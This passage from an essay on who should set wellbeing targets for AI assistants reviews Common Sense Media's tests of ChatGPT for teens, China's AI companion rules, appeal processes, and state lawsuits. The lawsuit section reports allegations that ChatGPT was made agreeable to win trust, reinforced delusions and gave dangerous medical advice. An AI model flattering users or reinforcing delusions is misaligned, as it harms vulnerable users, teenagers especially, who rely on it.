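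For the mental health tests, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Among responses to those 201, the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The share offering any hotline, professional or medical resource went from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the responses before the launch included a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child Safety Group Calls ChatGPT For Teens An Unacceptable Risk* on 8 October.

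That rating depends on how the group weighs severe but uncommon failures, and its clinicians thought much of what ChatGPT said in a crisis was sound. The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, so changes to the underlying model may explain some of the differences. In another test, the group talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no linked parent received an alert. OpenAI then told the group that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts were newer than that, so fewer accounts support the result than first appeared.

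Common Sense Media is also an advocate. According to the New York State Senate, it worked with Senator Kristen Gonzalez and the state attorney general's office to develop New York's ban. It published its test twenty days before the governor signed the ban. Its advocacy is a reason for another group to repeat the test, but not a reason to ignore the results. Common Sense Media described its methods in detail and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, but gave the company no say over the findings.

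Comment periods let people object before a rule takes effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January, according to its notice *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). The final version expressly excludes work assistants and educational services. The draft's article on scope had no such exception. Comments may have prompted that change, but the notice did not oblige the regulator to answer them. OpenAI has at times had an online form for comments on the Model Spec, also without promising replies.

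Existing appeals are mostly about individual cases. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can get the adult version back by verifying their age, and Chinese companies must handle complaints within stated times. Neither procedure lets someone challenge the rule itself. By contrast, when NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, rejects a drug, patient groups and manufacturers involved in the appraisal can appeal to a panel. The panel can send the decision back if NICE acted unfairly or unreasonably. A developer could similarly let groups that represent teenagers, parents or people with depression appeal against a new default.

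Lawsuits have more force but come after the damage. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and that no system can be perfect. The courts can decide whether OpenAI deceived or harmed people, but they won't decide what a good assistant should have aimed for. The suits may also give companies a reason to make their next published targets vaguer, if lawyers can use the current ones as evidence of broken promises. Legislators could prevent this by requiring specific targets.

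### Comparing the candidates

Daniels and Sabin designed their conditions for insurers, but the same four questions apply to anyone who sets a wellbeing target.

| Who decides | Public reasons | Relevance | Appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes rules, but few reasons for rejecting advice | Revenue may count without anyone admitting it | Feedback, with no duty to answer | Mostly courts, after harm |
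| User | Needs none for their own goals; the provider must explain the mode | The user's own goals | Can override at once | Needs an outside audit of the mode |
| Democratic state | Public bills and debates | Open to argument, though terms may be vague | Courts and elections | Fines and court orders |
| Public sample | Can publish votes and comments | Participants' reasons, on questions the organiser picks | Usually none | None unless someone promises to act |
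| Competing providers | Varies | Whatever persuades buyers | Switch provider | Licences, if a state grants them |

A democratic state does best on enforcement, and it can make a developer meet the other conditions. It can still fail to give reasons, as the two Secretaries did when they rejected 30 of the dietary committee's recommendations with only a tick in a table. Users do best on appeal, because they can change their own target faster than anyone else can. But their authority covers only their own lives, and the person who hasn't answered the text message never agreed to the user's choice of coach.

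These candidates could also share the authority. A state could require developers to publish their targets and answer appeals, an assembly could recommend the default, and users could choose another mode within legal limits. This would meet more of the conditions than any one body does alone, but companies and governments would have more chances to blame each other when something went wrong.

Relevance is the hardest condition to apply, because people who disagree about the good life also disagree about which reasons count. Most users would reject "it keeps people subscribed" as a reason for making an assistant clingy. Religious reasons are harder to judge, because a believer may sincerely think that prayer is the best answer to loneliness, but an atheist can't accept that as a reason for what an assistant tells everybody. This is less of a problem if users can choose a mode that suggests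 prayer, since only the believer who chooses it has to accept the reason. For the default mode, a developer would need reasons that both could accept. The assistant could suggest calling a friend, for example, because people of almost every outlook value friendship.
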